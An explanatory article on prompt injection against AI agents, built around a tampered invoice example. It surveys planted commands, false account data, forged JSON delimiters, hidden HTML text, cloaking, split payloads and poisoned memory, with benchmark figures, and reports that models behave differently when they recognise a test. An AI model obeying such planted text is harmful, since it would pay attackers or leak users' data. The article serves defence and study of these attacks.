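# Why input sanitisation and human review fall short for AI agents, and what the alternatives achieve

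## What does an AI agent read, and how can that text be turned against its user?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading content and calling tools to carry out a task for a user. The tools are ordinary software, such as programs that search a mailbox or make a bank transfer. Much of what an agent reads comes from people other than its user, some of whom have reasons to mislead it. Prompt injection is an attack that steers a model through text placed in its input. Researchers have known about this weakness since 2022, and nobody has removed it. It matters more for agents than for chatbots because an agent can spend money or send files before anyone looks at its output.

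### The agent loop

Suppose an AI office assistant can read a small company's mailbox and make payments from the company's bank account. On Friday, the user asks it to go through the week's emails and pay the invoices that are due.

The software around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, as *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Here the model requests a list of the week's emails. The software runs the tool and appends the result to the prompt, and the model reads the longer prompt and responds again. It requests the text of one email, then of another. When an email contains an invoice, the model requests a payment with a payee, an amount and an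 account number, all copied from the email. The loop stops when the model produces a final message to the user.

A model's context window is the single sequence of text (and images) that it reads before producing its next output. Engineers also use the term for the maximum length of that sequence, as Bolin does. In Codex, each new prompt normally contains all of the previous one, so an email that the agent opened at step three is still in the window at step thirty, when the payment goes out. Codex condenses the history once it passes a certain length, and a sentence from an old email may or may not survive that. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system partly as one that acts far more often than a person checks it.

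Untrusted content is anything in the context window that someone other than the user or the developer could have written. In the invoice task, that is most of the text. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role, such as "developer" or "user", to indicate how much weight it should carry. But the model receives the roles and the emails in one sequence, and *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies the root cause as the lack of any enforced boundary between instructions and data in that sequence. Even a single email mixes text from different sources. In the paper's example, the mail service supplies the sender's address, while the sender writes the subject line and the body.

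### Direct and indirect prompt injection

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside published a demonstration with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. He instructed the model to translate a text into French, but the text was an instruction to ignore the translation and output a silly phrase. GPT-3 output the phrase, and did so again after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", after an older attack on databases. Preamble had already reported the flaw privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Jon Cefalu with that report.

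In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) uses the term indirect prompt injection for attacks that plant instructions in content the system fetches while serving an innocent user. The researchers' targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page a user had open. They found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They also named email, one of many routes by which outside text reaches a model.

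An indirect attack involves a user with a legitimate task, an agent, and an outside source that the agent consults. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as an authority mismatch. For example, the agent follows instructions in an email whose writer has no authority to direct it.

People often confuse indirect injection with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to talk a model into something its developer forbids. *PIPETTE* (2026) separates the two by who controls the input. A jailbreaker's own request is harmful, so the model only has to refuse it. In an indirect injection, the user's request is harmless, but someone has planted text in data that the agent needs for the job. An office assistant that refused to read suspicious emails would be safe from text planted in them, but it would also miss some real bills it was supposed to pay.

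### The invoice, tampered with in two ways

Suppose an attacker wrote one of the week's emails, which appears to come from a regular supplier. The email could cause harm in either of two ways, and the difference matters for every defence.

In the planted-command version, the email contains an invoice and an instruction for any AI agent that reads it to transfer money to another account. The instruction may be invisible to a human reader. The attack works if the agent treats the instruction as though the user had written it.

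In the false-account version, the email is a normal-looking invoice for work the supplier really did, but the bank account number on it belongs to the attacker. The email contains no command, and the agent pays the attacker by doing what the user asked.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a similar pair of banking examples. In the first, called action switching, the user wants to move a refund into savings, but the planted text makes the agent use a different tool and pay a bill instead. In the second, called parameter manipulation, the user wants to split the cost of a team dinner with a colleague. The agent uses the right tool and pays the right person, but sends the wrong amount because the planted text contains a false "correction" to the price.

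Choi and colleagues put a related distinction into symbols. Write $I$ for the instructions in the context window, $D_T$ for trusted data such as the sender's address, $D_U$ for untrusted data such as the body of an email, and $D_A$ for the text that the attacker adds to the body. A planted command succeeds when

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \,\|\, D_A)) \approx LLM(I \,\|\, D_A, (D_T, D_U)),$$

that is, when the model's output is nearly what it would have been had the attacker's text stood among the instructions. What they call agent data injection succeeds when the output is nearly what it would have been had $D_A$ stood in $D_T$. Their attacker might, for instance, write the body of one email so that the model reads part of it as a second email from a trusted colleague.

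In its plainest form, the false account number works without either mistake. It stays in $D_U$, the model correctly reads it as something an email contains, and the agent uses it because the user's request gave it nothing else to rely on. Whether to call this prompt injection is partly a matter of preference. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* limits indirect prompt injection to embedded instructions, while Choi and colleagues include disguised data. The victim loses the money in both versions, and both count as prompt injection under the broad definition, which is steering a model through text placed in its input.

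Choi and colleagues' tests show that a defence can stop nearly all planted instructions and still do poorly against false data. Against the strongest agent defences they tested, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while false data disguised as trusted records succeeded in up to 50.0%. Because that data was disguised, these figures don't measure how often a plain wrong account number would get through.

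Criminals already use both methods. A false invoice can work even when no AI reads it. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails, found in August, that pressed accounts departments for payments of nearly $50,000. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, cited in Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*, says small firms often approve payments and changes of bank details based on an email, without independent verification. An agent that copies account numbers out of emails also relies on unverified details.

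Attackers now plant commands for AI agents in invoice emails. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda reported phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign very close to the example here, which another security company, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October. The emails carried false invoices for around $88,000, went mostly to financial controllers, and contained text written for email agents and invisible to human readers.

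### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code for users, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, found that it did, and let it overwrite the billing records.

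The compiler had the right to access that file, but the user didn't. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to keep the two separate. A confused deputy is a program that has authority and is tricked into using it by someone who doesn't. The office assistant fits this description because it has the user's authority over the bank account, and a stranger's email can determine how it uses that authority.

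Hardy's user never gave the compiler an improper command. He supplied a file name where it expected one. The original confused deputy case is therefore closer to the false account number than to the planted command, which suggests that catching commands would solve only part of the problem.

Hardy's solution was to give the program the file together with permission to write to it, so that users could name only files they were allowed to write to themselves. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C doubts that the model itself can be fixed this way. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

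### How researchers measure attacks and defences

Sanitisation means removing, escaping or rewriting parts of untrusted content before the model reads it, for example by stripping invisible text from emails. A detector is a program or model that checks content for prompt injections, so that the system can block anything flagged.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with a defence switched on. Both measures are needed because an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero but also a utility of zero. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a detector or reviewer blocks. If an office receives 300 harmless emails a week, a detector with a false positive rate of 2% will block about six of them, possibly including a bill.

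*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind, with 97 user tasks in simulated workplaces and 629 test cases that each pair a user's task with an attacker's goal. One banking task is to pay a bill saved as a text file, and one attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Fixed code then inspects the simulated bank to check whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's goal was met. *AgentDojo* doesn't use a language model for this check because a successful injection might hijack that model too.

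They also argued against testing with a fixed list of attacks, since it is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed or optimised against the defence being tested. *AutoDojo* (2026) shows that a fixed attack can make a defence look more effective than it is. On the AgentDojo tasks, a fixed attack succeeded against the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro less than 10% of the time with no defence. Adding a detector called PIGuard reduced that to 0.0%, but utility in the absence of attacks fell by over a third, from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that AutoDojo generated then got past the detector in 8.2% of cases, a higher success rate than the fixed attack had achieved with no defence.

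A rate of 8.2% can understate the risk, because an attacker can send more than one email. Some researchers therefore also report the share of cases in which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) does. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. This is only a rough guide to how fast small rates add up, because real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one wording may also resist similar ones.

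Attacks also tend to succeed more often when the user's request leaves more for the agent to decide. With Gemini-2.5-Flash and no defence, *AutoDojo* reports attack success rates on banking tasks of 66.7% for the most open requests, 23.2% for those in between and 13.9% for fully specified ones. The groups are small and the figures noisy, though the other task areas generally follow the same order. "Pay the invoices that are due" specifies the kind of action but leaves the payee, amount and account to the emails, so it presumably falls in the middle group. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns users against telling an agent to review their emails and do whatever is needed. The advice is sensible, but following it means giving up some of the convenience that makes people want an agent.

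Most people who hear about the tampered invoice think of one of two remedies. The first is to use sanitisation or a detector, so that the email is blocked or made harmless before it reaches the model. The second is to have a person read what the agent reads, or approve each payment before it goes out. The sanitiser or detector would have to catch an account number that looks like any other, and the person would have to notice the same wrong digits among a week's worth of correct ones.

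## Why can't untrusted text be escaped the way database input is?

Web programmers faced a similar problem long before language models. Their sites built database commands out of text that strangers typed into forms, and attackers used the forms to insert their own commands. This attack, called SQL injection, is now rare on websites because programmers have a reliable way to prevent it. David C, in a comparison published for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, calls it dangerous to expect the same solution to work for prompt injection.

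### How a database keeps commands and data apart

SQL is the language in which programs send requests to a database. Suppose the company with the office assistant also has a form where staff look up a supplier's phone number. When someone types "Hill", the program behind the form pastes the name into a request:

```
SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'Hill'
```

The database reads this with a parser, a component that splits the request into parts by the rules of a fixed grammar. One rule is that a quotation mark opens a piece of data and the next one closes it. Then someone looks up O'Brien:

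```
SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = 'O'Brien'
```

The parser takes "O" as the data and reads everything after the apostrophe as part of the command. "Brien" isn't valid code, so the database returns an error. An attacker would replace it with valid code, such as an extra condition that is true of every supplier, and the database would return the whole list.

Escaping prevents this by doubling every quotation mark in the typed text, so that the parser receives `'O''Brien'`. The grammar defines a doubled mark inside data as an ordinary apostrophe, so the data ends where the programmer intended. This works because only a few characters can end a piece of data, and the parser treats them the same way every time.

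But programmers sometimes forget to escape text. A parameterised query, or prepared statement, removes that risk. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name should go, and sends the typed text separately. The database has already fixed the structure of the command, so nothing in the text can change it. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) recommends borrowing this idea for language models by having the application specify which text is instruction and which is data.

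Even an exact equivalent of parameterised queries for AI agents wouldn't catch the false account number, because parameterised queries don't check whether data is true.

### A language model has no such parser

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens so far. David C points out that nothing in this process distinguishes data from instructions. Even the role labels are tokens in the same sequence, and a standard model has no second input that could take in an email after the instructions are fixed.

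There is also no short list of dangerous characters to escape, because almost any sentence can function as an instruction. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, give the example of a polite request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account. This is a normal errand when it comes from the user but may be an attack when it appears in a document, so a program that checks only the words can't distinguish the two. Even a sentence that isn't phrased as a command, such as "Our account details have changed", can redirect a payment.

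This would matter less if models reliably used role labels to identify the source of a passage, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a passage's style can outweigh its label. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on identical passages wrapped in different role labels, so that it could learn only the effect of the labels. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. On average, the probe gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text.

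That case study used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, but other models showed the same pattern. The confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Developers can train a model to give the labels more weight, which makes misreadings less likely but doesn't add a parser. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely as SQL injection. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* leaves open whether anyone could build a model that takes commands and untrusted input through one channel and is immune to these attacks.

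### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, turned the missing boundary into something measurable. They treat a model as a function $g$ with two inputs, a task $s$ and some data $d$. They add a probe string $x$, a short unrelated instruction, first to the data and then to the task, and compare the model's outputs. The separation score is

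$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; D\big(g(s,\, x+d),\; g(s+x,\, d)\big),$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the examples come and $D$ measures how different two distributions of outputs are. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would score zero. Choi and colleagues define a successful planted command by the same comparison.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the researchers estimate it with probes, which are questions whose answers are easy to spot. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a disappointing product launch, and the probe is "What is a group of crows called?" A model that treats the probe as data has no reason to output "murder", but a model that obeys it almost certainly will. The estimated score is the share of probes that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data, counting only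 those it answers when they are in the task. If a model answers 80 probes in the task and still answers 20 of them in the data, its score is 75%.

On 9,160 such examples, nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. More capable models did not do better, and GPT-4 scored 20.8% against 56.6% for GPT-3.5. A prompt explaining which block of text to obey raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had helped to write the test, which may have inflated its score. The same approach did not improve Gemma-7B's score. Further training raised the average score of the seven open models to 95.5%, but they then answered only 50.0% of the probes they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%.

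These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the definition is still in use. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a change to the model itself. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the method applies a fixed rotation to those numbers whenever the application has classed the token as data. An attacker's text can't undo the rotation, which makes this the closest thing here to a placeholder in a query. The method raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. But the model still has to learn how to treat rotated tokens, and on one set of injection tests the average attack success rate fell only from 45.6% to 28.1%.

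### Four substitutes for escaping

Developers who can't change the model can still change the text before the model reads it.

The simplest method is to delete known attack phrases, such as a sentence in an email telling the reader to ignore previous instructions. David C warns against relying on this because an attacker can rephrase the sentence in endless ways. Deleting invisible text is more useful because it forces the attacker to write where people can see, but visible text can still deceive an agent. Choi and colleagues deceived web agents with an ordinary, visible product review, even though the agents' page reader already removed invisible content.

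Delimiters leave the untrusted text unchanged but put a marker before and after it, and the developer instructs the model not to obey anything in between. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested this as the weakest form of a technique they call spotlighting. They used 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to output a single keyword. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half, from around 60%. An attacker who knows the closing marker can write it into the document and continue as though the untrusted part were over. The developer can prevent this by choosing a new random marker each time. With $k$ characters drawn from a set of $N$, the chance of a correct guess is $1/N^k$, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of thirty. But the model still reads the text between the markers and may still act on it.

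A stronger form, datamarking, spreads the marker throughout the text. "Pay by Friday" becomes "Pay^by^Friday", and the prompt includes a note that text in this form is only data. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised text marked this way, attack success fell from about 50% to about 3%, and the model did as well on standard language tests as before. The simple version fails if the attacker writes without spaces, so Hines and colleagues recommend placing the markers at random positions.

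Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that a model can tell it apart from instructions, but its developers admitted that they didn't clearly understand why it worked. Google tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this version worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an attack. If so, the markers protect the model more by garbling the text than by labelling it. The Gemini team expected the defence to do badly against attacks in some languages.

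In the third form of spotlighting, the software encodes the document, for example in base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits that capable models can decode. Attack success on GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 0.0% for summaries and 1.8% for questions about a document. But that model made decoding mistakes, and its performance on ordinary tasks dropped sharply. GPT-4 handled encoded text much better. A simple letter-substitution cipher is unsafe for this purpose, because an attacker can write gibberish that the defender's encoding step turns into a readable command.

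All these figures come from 2023 models and an attack that wasn't adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested spotlighting on AgentDojo with adaptive attacks. The success rate rose from as low as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95% with an automated search, and human testers found 265 successful attacks. The test used delimiters, which Hines and colleagues had advised against, so the result is weaker evidence about datamarking or encoding. But those methods also depend on the model respecting a mark, and Hines and colleagues never described either as perfectly secure.

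Hines and colleagues compared language models to old telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as the conversation. Hobbyists learned to imitate the tones and made free long-distance calls. The telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate network, but Hines and colleagues saw no straightforward way to do the same with the language models of 2024.

The fourth substitute is paraphrasing, in which another model restates the email in its own words and the agent reads only the restatement. An experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests why this might help. One of their attacks plants text in the style of a model's private reasoning, so that the model treats it as its own. When they had another model rewrite the planted text to keep the argument but remove the style, the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They ran the experiment to find out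 why the attack worked, so it doesn't show how well paraphrasing would work against an attacker who expected it. A faithful paraphrase of "pay this account instead" is still an instruction to pay that account. The attacker can also target the paraphrasing model, since it has to read the original. That model must also copy account numbers and web addresses exactly, including false ones.

### When the escaping is correct and the model misreads it

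Choi and colleagues test escaping most directly, with attacks that disguise false data as trusted records. The attacks depend on what they call a probabilistic delimiter, a run of characters that the tool treats as plain text but the model mistakenly treats as a boundary.

Many tools return their results in JSON, which uses quotation marks and braces to separate records and fields. An attacker can try to forge a colleague's email by sending a message whose body looks like the end of one record and the start of another. A well-built mail tool escapes the attacker's quotation marks by putting a backslash before each one, so any ordinary program that reads the result will find a single email. The model may still read it as two emails, even though this kind of escaping would defeat an injection attack on a database.

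The researchers tested this on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 112 test cases in JSON and 45 in a format that agents use for web pages. The models answered simple questions, such as who had sent an email or how many events were in a calendar. With escaped quotation marks, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of JSON cases, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 still accepted the false record 38.8% of the time when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks, so the characters hardly needed to resemble real JSON. The completeness of the forged record mattered more, since fragments succeeded in only 11.8% to 20.0% of cases.

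A sanitiser therefore can't remove only quotation marks. The one Choi and colleagues tested stripped many kinds of quotes, brackets and similar characters from every field an outsider could write to. In the table, utility is the share of questions answered correctly when there was no attack, and each cell gives the percentage before and after sanitisation.

| Model | JSON: attack success | JSON: utility | Web page: attack success | Web page: utility |
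|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8 → 3.0 | 84.8 → 67.9 | 100.0 → 8.3 | 97.8 → 68.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3 → 0.0 | 83.0 → 70.5 | 100.0 → 0.0 | 97.8 → 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3 → 0.0 | 81.2 → 71.4 | 33.3 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3 → 1.5 | 83.9 → 70.5 | 60.0 → 26.7 | 100.0 → 77.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3 → 1.5 | 84.8 → 69.6 | 33.3 → 0.0 | 97.8 → 67.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3 → 3.0 | 83.9 → 72.3 | 93.3 → 18.3 | 97.8 → 80.6 |

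Sanitisation stopped most of the attacks, but utility fell by 10 to 17 points on JSON and by 17 to 31 on web pages. The sanitiser strips characters that appear in web addresses and file paths, which the models needed to answer. A less strict sanitiser could leave anything that looks like a web address unchanged, but an attacker could then try to hide a delimiter inside one.

Random labels reduce utility less. The researchers added six unpredictable characters to each field name and told the model to trust only fields that carried them. Attack success on JSON fell to between 0.0% and 3.0%, and utility barely changed for most models. OpenAI's browser agent ChatGPT Atlas already assigns unpredictable numbers to page elements, and it resisted an attack that worked on three other web agents. In that attack, a product review contained a line of text that looked like a "Read More" button but carried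 the number of the page's real "Buy Now" button.

The protection was weaker when an agent had whole tasks to do. On a version of AgentDojo with 108 forged-data attacks, random labels reduced GPT-5.2's attack success rate from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a transaction in an account history. An agent told to pay all due invoices would seem to be exposed in the same way. Only one of the defences brought the rate to zero. It worked outside the model, tracking the origin of every piece of data, and it reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

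### Instructions the agent is supposed to follow

If a developer found a way to make a model ignore every instruction in untrusted content, many agents would be unable to do their jobs. An invoice is a request for payment, with instructions on how and when to pay. A form has instructions on what to enter in each box. A user who asks a coding agent to install a program wants the agent to follow the installation instructions in its README file.

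Attackers can exploit this by adding a step. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in real README files telling an agent to send a private file to an outsider. They presented some of these instructions as a backup or a company policy to make them look like ordinary setup advice. A commercial agent with control of a computer complied in up to 85% of trials. The researchers then tested 12 rule-based defences and 6 based on language models. Neither kind reliably caught the planted steps without also flagging too many harmless files.

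Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentDyn* that the content in earlier benchmarks rarely includes helpful instructions, so a defence can score well by discarding every instruction. They wrote 60 tasks that each require the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction, such as a checkout page's notice to log in first. ProtectAI and PIGuard, two filters that had done well on older tests, couldn't distinguish these instructions from attacks, and utility fell to nearly zero. Li and colleagues also observe that the same sentence may deserve trust in a site's official interface but not in a customer review. A filter that receives only the sentence can't determine where it came from.

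## By how many routes does outside text reach an agent?

Chat services often check what a user types before the model reads it. For an agent, this filter misses most of the danger, because nearly everything an agent reads bypasses the input box. In the invoice task, the user types one harmless sentence, and the false invoice arrives several steps later as the result of a tool call.

### Nine routes

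| Route | Who can write to it | When it enters the context window |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's operator, and anyone who can post a comment or review | When the agent opens the page |
| Emails and documents | Anyone who knows the address or can edit a shared folder | When the agent opens the item |
| Images and audio | Whoever made or altered the file | When the model processes the file |
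| Search results | Anyone who can publish a page and get it ranked | When the agent searches |
| Retrieval stores | Anyone whose pages or files the system indexes | When a later question matches a stored passage |
| Tool descriptions and outputs | The tool's supplier, and anyone whose data the tool returns | Descriptions before the task starts, outputs after each call |
| Long-term memory | The agent, when it summarises text from any other route | In a later session |
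| Skill and rule files | The file's author, and anyone who can change it | At the start, or when the agent loads the file |
| Messages from other agents | The other agent, whoever influenced it, and sometimes an impostor | When the message arrives |

The routes overlap, since a document can contain an image and a search result usually leads to a web page.

Attackers can post text on websites they don't own. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) used copies of six services, including Amazon, Gmail and LinkedIn, because users write much of their content. Getting a new page into search results is harder, though less so for a "data void", a topic that few pages cover. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) used ChatGPT to write believable articles, with links to real government and academic sources, for fictional websites.

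Skill files and rule files are a special problem because the agent is supposed to obey them. A skill file tells an agent how to do one kind of job, and a rule file gives a coding agent standing instructions for a project. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) cites earlier tests in which poisoned rule files hijacked AI coding editors in up to 84% of attempts.

Their own study covers GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. They searched 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments for text addressed to AI agents but invisible to people, and confirmed 2,281 cases. In two-thirds of these cases, projects were coordinating their own agents, for example by marking a task as taken. Ten projects used such markers to record approvals or skipped checks, although anyone who can comment could post an identical marker.

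### Sorting attacks by what they target

Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Traps*, a paper from Google DeepMind, sort attacks by the part of the system they target. Their six types are:

- Content injection traps target perception, using text that the agent's software reads and people don't see.
- Semantic manipulation traps target reasoning, using slanted wording or false authority instead of commands.
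- Cognitive state traps target memory and learning, for example by adding false records to a retrieval store.
- Behavioural control traps target action, using explicit commands such as an order to send private data to a stranger.
- Systemic traps target many agents at once. A fabricated financial report might make thousands of trading agents sell together.
- Human-in-the-loop traps target the supervisor, for example by making the agent write a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

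One attack can belong to several types. The planted command in the invoice email is a behavioural control trap, and it is also a content injection trap if the attacker makes it invisible. The false account number doesn't clearly fit any type. It most resembles the false records in the third type, but it works without anyone storing it.

*AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI security agents, notes that the same kind of trap can reach an agent through visible text, an HTML comment or an accessibility label, and that a single route can carry several kinds of trap.

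The evidence is much stronger for some types than for others. The paper calls the systemic and human-in-the-loop types more theoretical, and much of its support for them comes from older research on markets, games and human psychology. Franklin has said that every type has a documented proof of concept, though, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*.

### What a person sees and what an agent reads

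In July 2026 someone filed a bug report with the project behind Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. On the GitHub website it looked like an ordinary crash report. The raw text also contained an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display but which a program fetching the report receives. According to Nakibly and Babo, the comment was aimed at the project's own agent for spotting duplicate reports. It contained instructions to copy a secret access token to a place where a later step could leak it.

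A page can hide text from human readers by matching it to the background colour, shrinking it to nothing or positioning it off screen. It can also carry text in metadata written for search engines, in labels for screen readers, or in headers that the server sends before the page. Some Unicode characters have no visible shape. Small changes to the pixels of an image or the sound of an audio file can also encode instructions, which a filter that reads only text cannot check. Research cited by Franklin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can follow such instructions when a user asks an innocent question about the file.

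With cloaking, a server tries to detect AI agents from their browser and behaviour, and sends them a different page that looks the same as the one people see. Even a person who opened the same address and carefully inspected the source code would find nothing wrong, because the server would send them the ordinary page.

The format in which a model receives a page also affects how often it follows injected instructions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took 100 injections from real websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of cases when they received plain text, 1.1% with HTML or a browser snapshot, and 0.2% with the server's raw response. Converting a page to plain text deletes the markup that shows a passage was hidden, even though it seems to clean the page. The rate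 for raw responses is low partly because 25.8% of those trials ended in errors, mostly from pages too long for the model.

*AI Agent Traps* reports that hidden instructions changed 15–29% of summaries in one study, Verma and Yadav's *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025). They built 282 web pages, half clean and half with an instruction placed by one of eight methods. Llama 4 Scout followed the instruction on 41 of 140 pages (29%) and Gemma 9B IT on 22 (16%). In one case, a summary of customer reviews was written in the voice of a pirate.

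Every success came from four of the eight methods: page metadata, HTML comments, transparent text and hidden scripts. Franklin and colleagues give screen-reader labels as an example of where the instructions were placed, but those labels never worked in this test. Both models are fairly old, and neither had tools. The result shows that hidden text can change what a model writes, but not that it can make an agent take an action such as paying a bill.

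### How often agents are diverted, and how often the attacker wins

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that could take actions on working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a discussion forum. The attacker could only do what an ordinary user can, such as posting an issue or a comment. A user gave the agent a simple job, such as upvoting a post, and the attacker used planted text to try to make it do something harmful, such as deleting a project or changing the account's email address. With 21 attacker goals, two user tasks for each and two styles of injection, each agent faced 84 cases.

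Evtimov and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the agent had been diverted from the user's task, and fixed rules to check whether the attacker's goal had been reached. The table gives results with a basic defence in place.

| Model | Agent diverted | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 51.2% | 2.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 3.6% |
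| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.6% | 1.2% |

The often-quoted figure of 86% therefore applies to only one model, and even that model completed the attack in only about one case in six. Many diverted agents clicked the wrong thing or drifted back to the user's task, which Evtimov and colleagues called "security through incompetence". The agents also struggled with ordinary work. On harder tasks from the same two sites, with no attack, o1 succeeded 21% of the time and GPT-4o at most 19%. As agents become more capable, they will also get better at completing attackers' tasks, unless they become harder to divert.

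Later work gives reasons to doubt low scores on such tests. *WARP* examined six frontier models on four benchmarks, including WASP and AgentDojo. When asked what a run was for, the models classified more than half of the runs on every benchmark as tests. On one benchmark, adding an explicit sign that it was a test lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points, so attacks may succeed more often in real use than in tests. *MUZZLE*, a system that adjusts its attacks after watching how an agent responds, found 44 new attacks on four web applications, including three that crossed from one application to another.

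### Attacks in pieces, and false facts that wait

An attacker can divide a payload so that each part looks harmless. Suppose one email says that a supplier's payments now go through a finance partner, and a second email, two days later, introduces the partner and attaches its account details. Both look like normal business messages, so a filter that checks one email at a time would find nothing to block. Checking combinations quickly becomes impractical, because a week's 300 emails contain 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. A filter could read the whole week at once, but it would have to work out what the messages mean together, as the agent does.

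*WASP* included a simple version of this. In one style of injection, the visible post said only that a function had moved and gave a link. The harmful instruction was in the link's address, where the agent usually found it after clicking. This style diverted Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 85.7% of cases, compared with 31.0% when the post stated everything openly. But it didn't help attackers reach their goal, which they did in 4.8% of cases with the link and 7.1% without it.

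*WebTrap* (2026) spreads its text over three pages that the agent is likely to visit. The first piece only steers the agent towards the second, and the researchers generated it without reference to the attacker's goal. Franklin and colleagues also describe a version in which several agents each read one fragment, and the full instruction appears only when the agents pool their results. Franklin and colleagues call this more hypothetical than the others.

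An agent's memory can separate the parts of an attack in time. Suppose an attacker sends an email in March claiming that a supplier has changed banks, and the assistant saves the new account number as a note. In June the supplier sends a real invoice and asks for payment to the "usual account". The assistant looks up its note and pays the attacker. Nothing in June's inbox is false, and the note now looks like the assistant's own knowledge.

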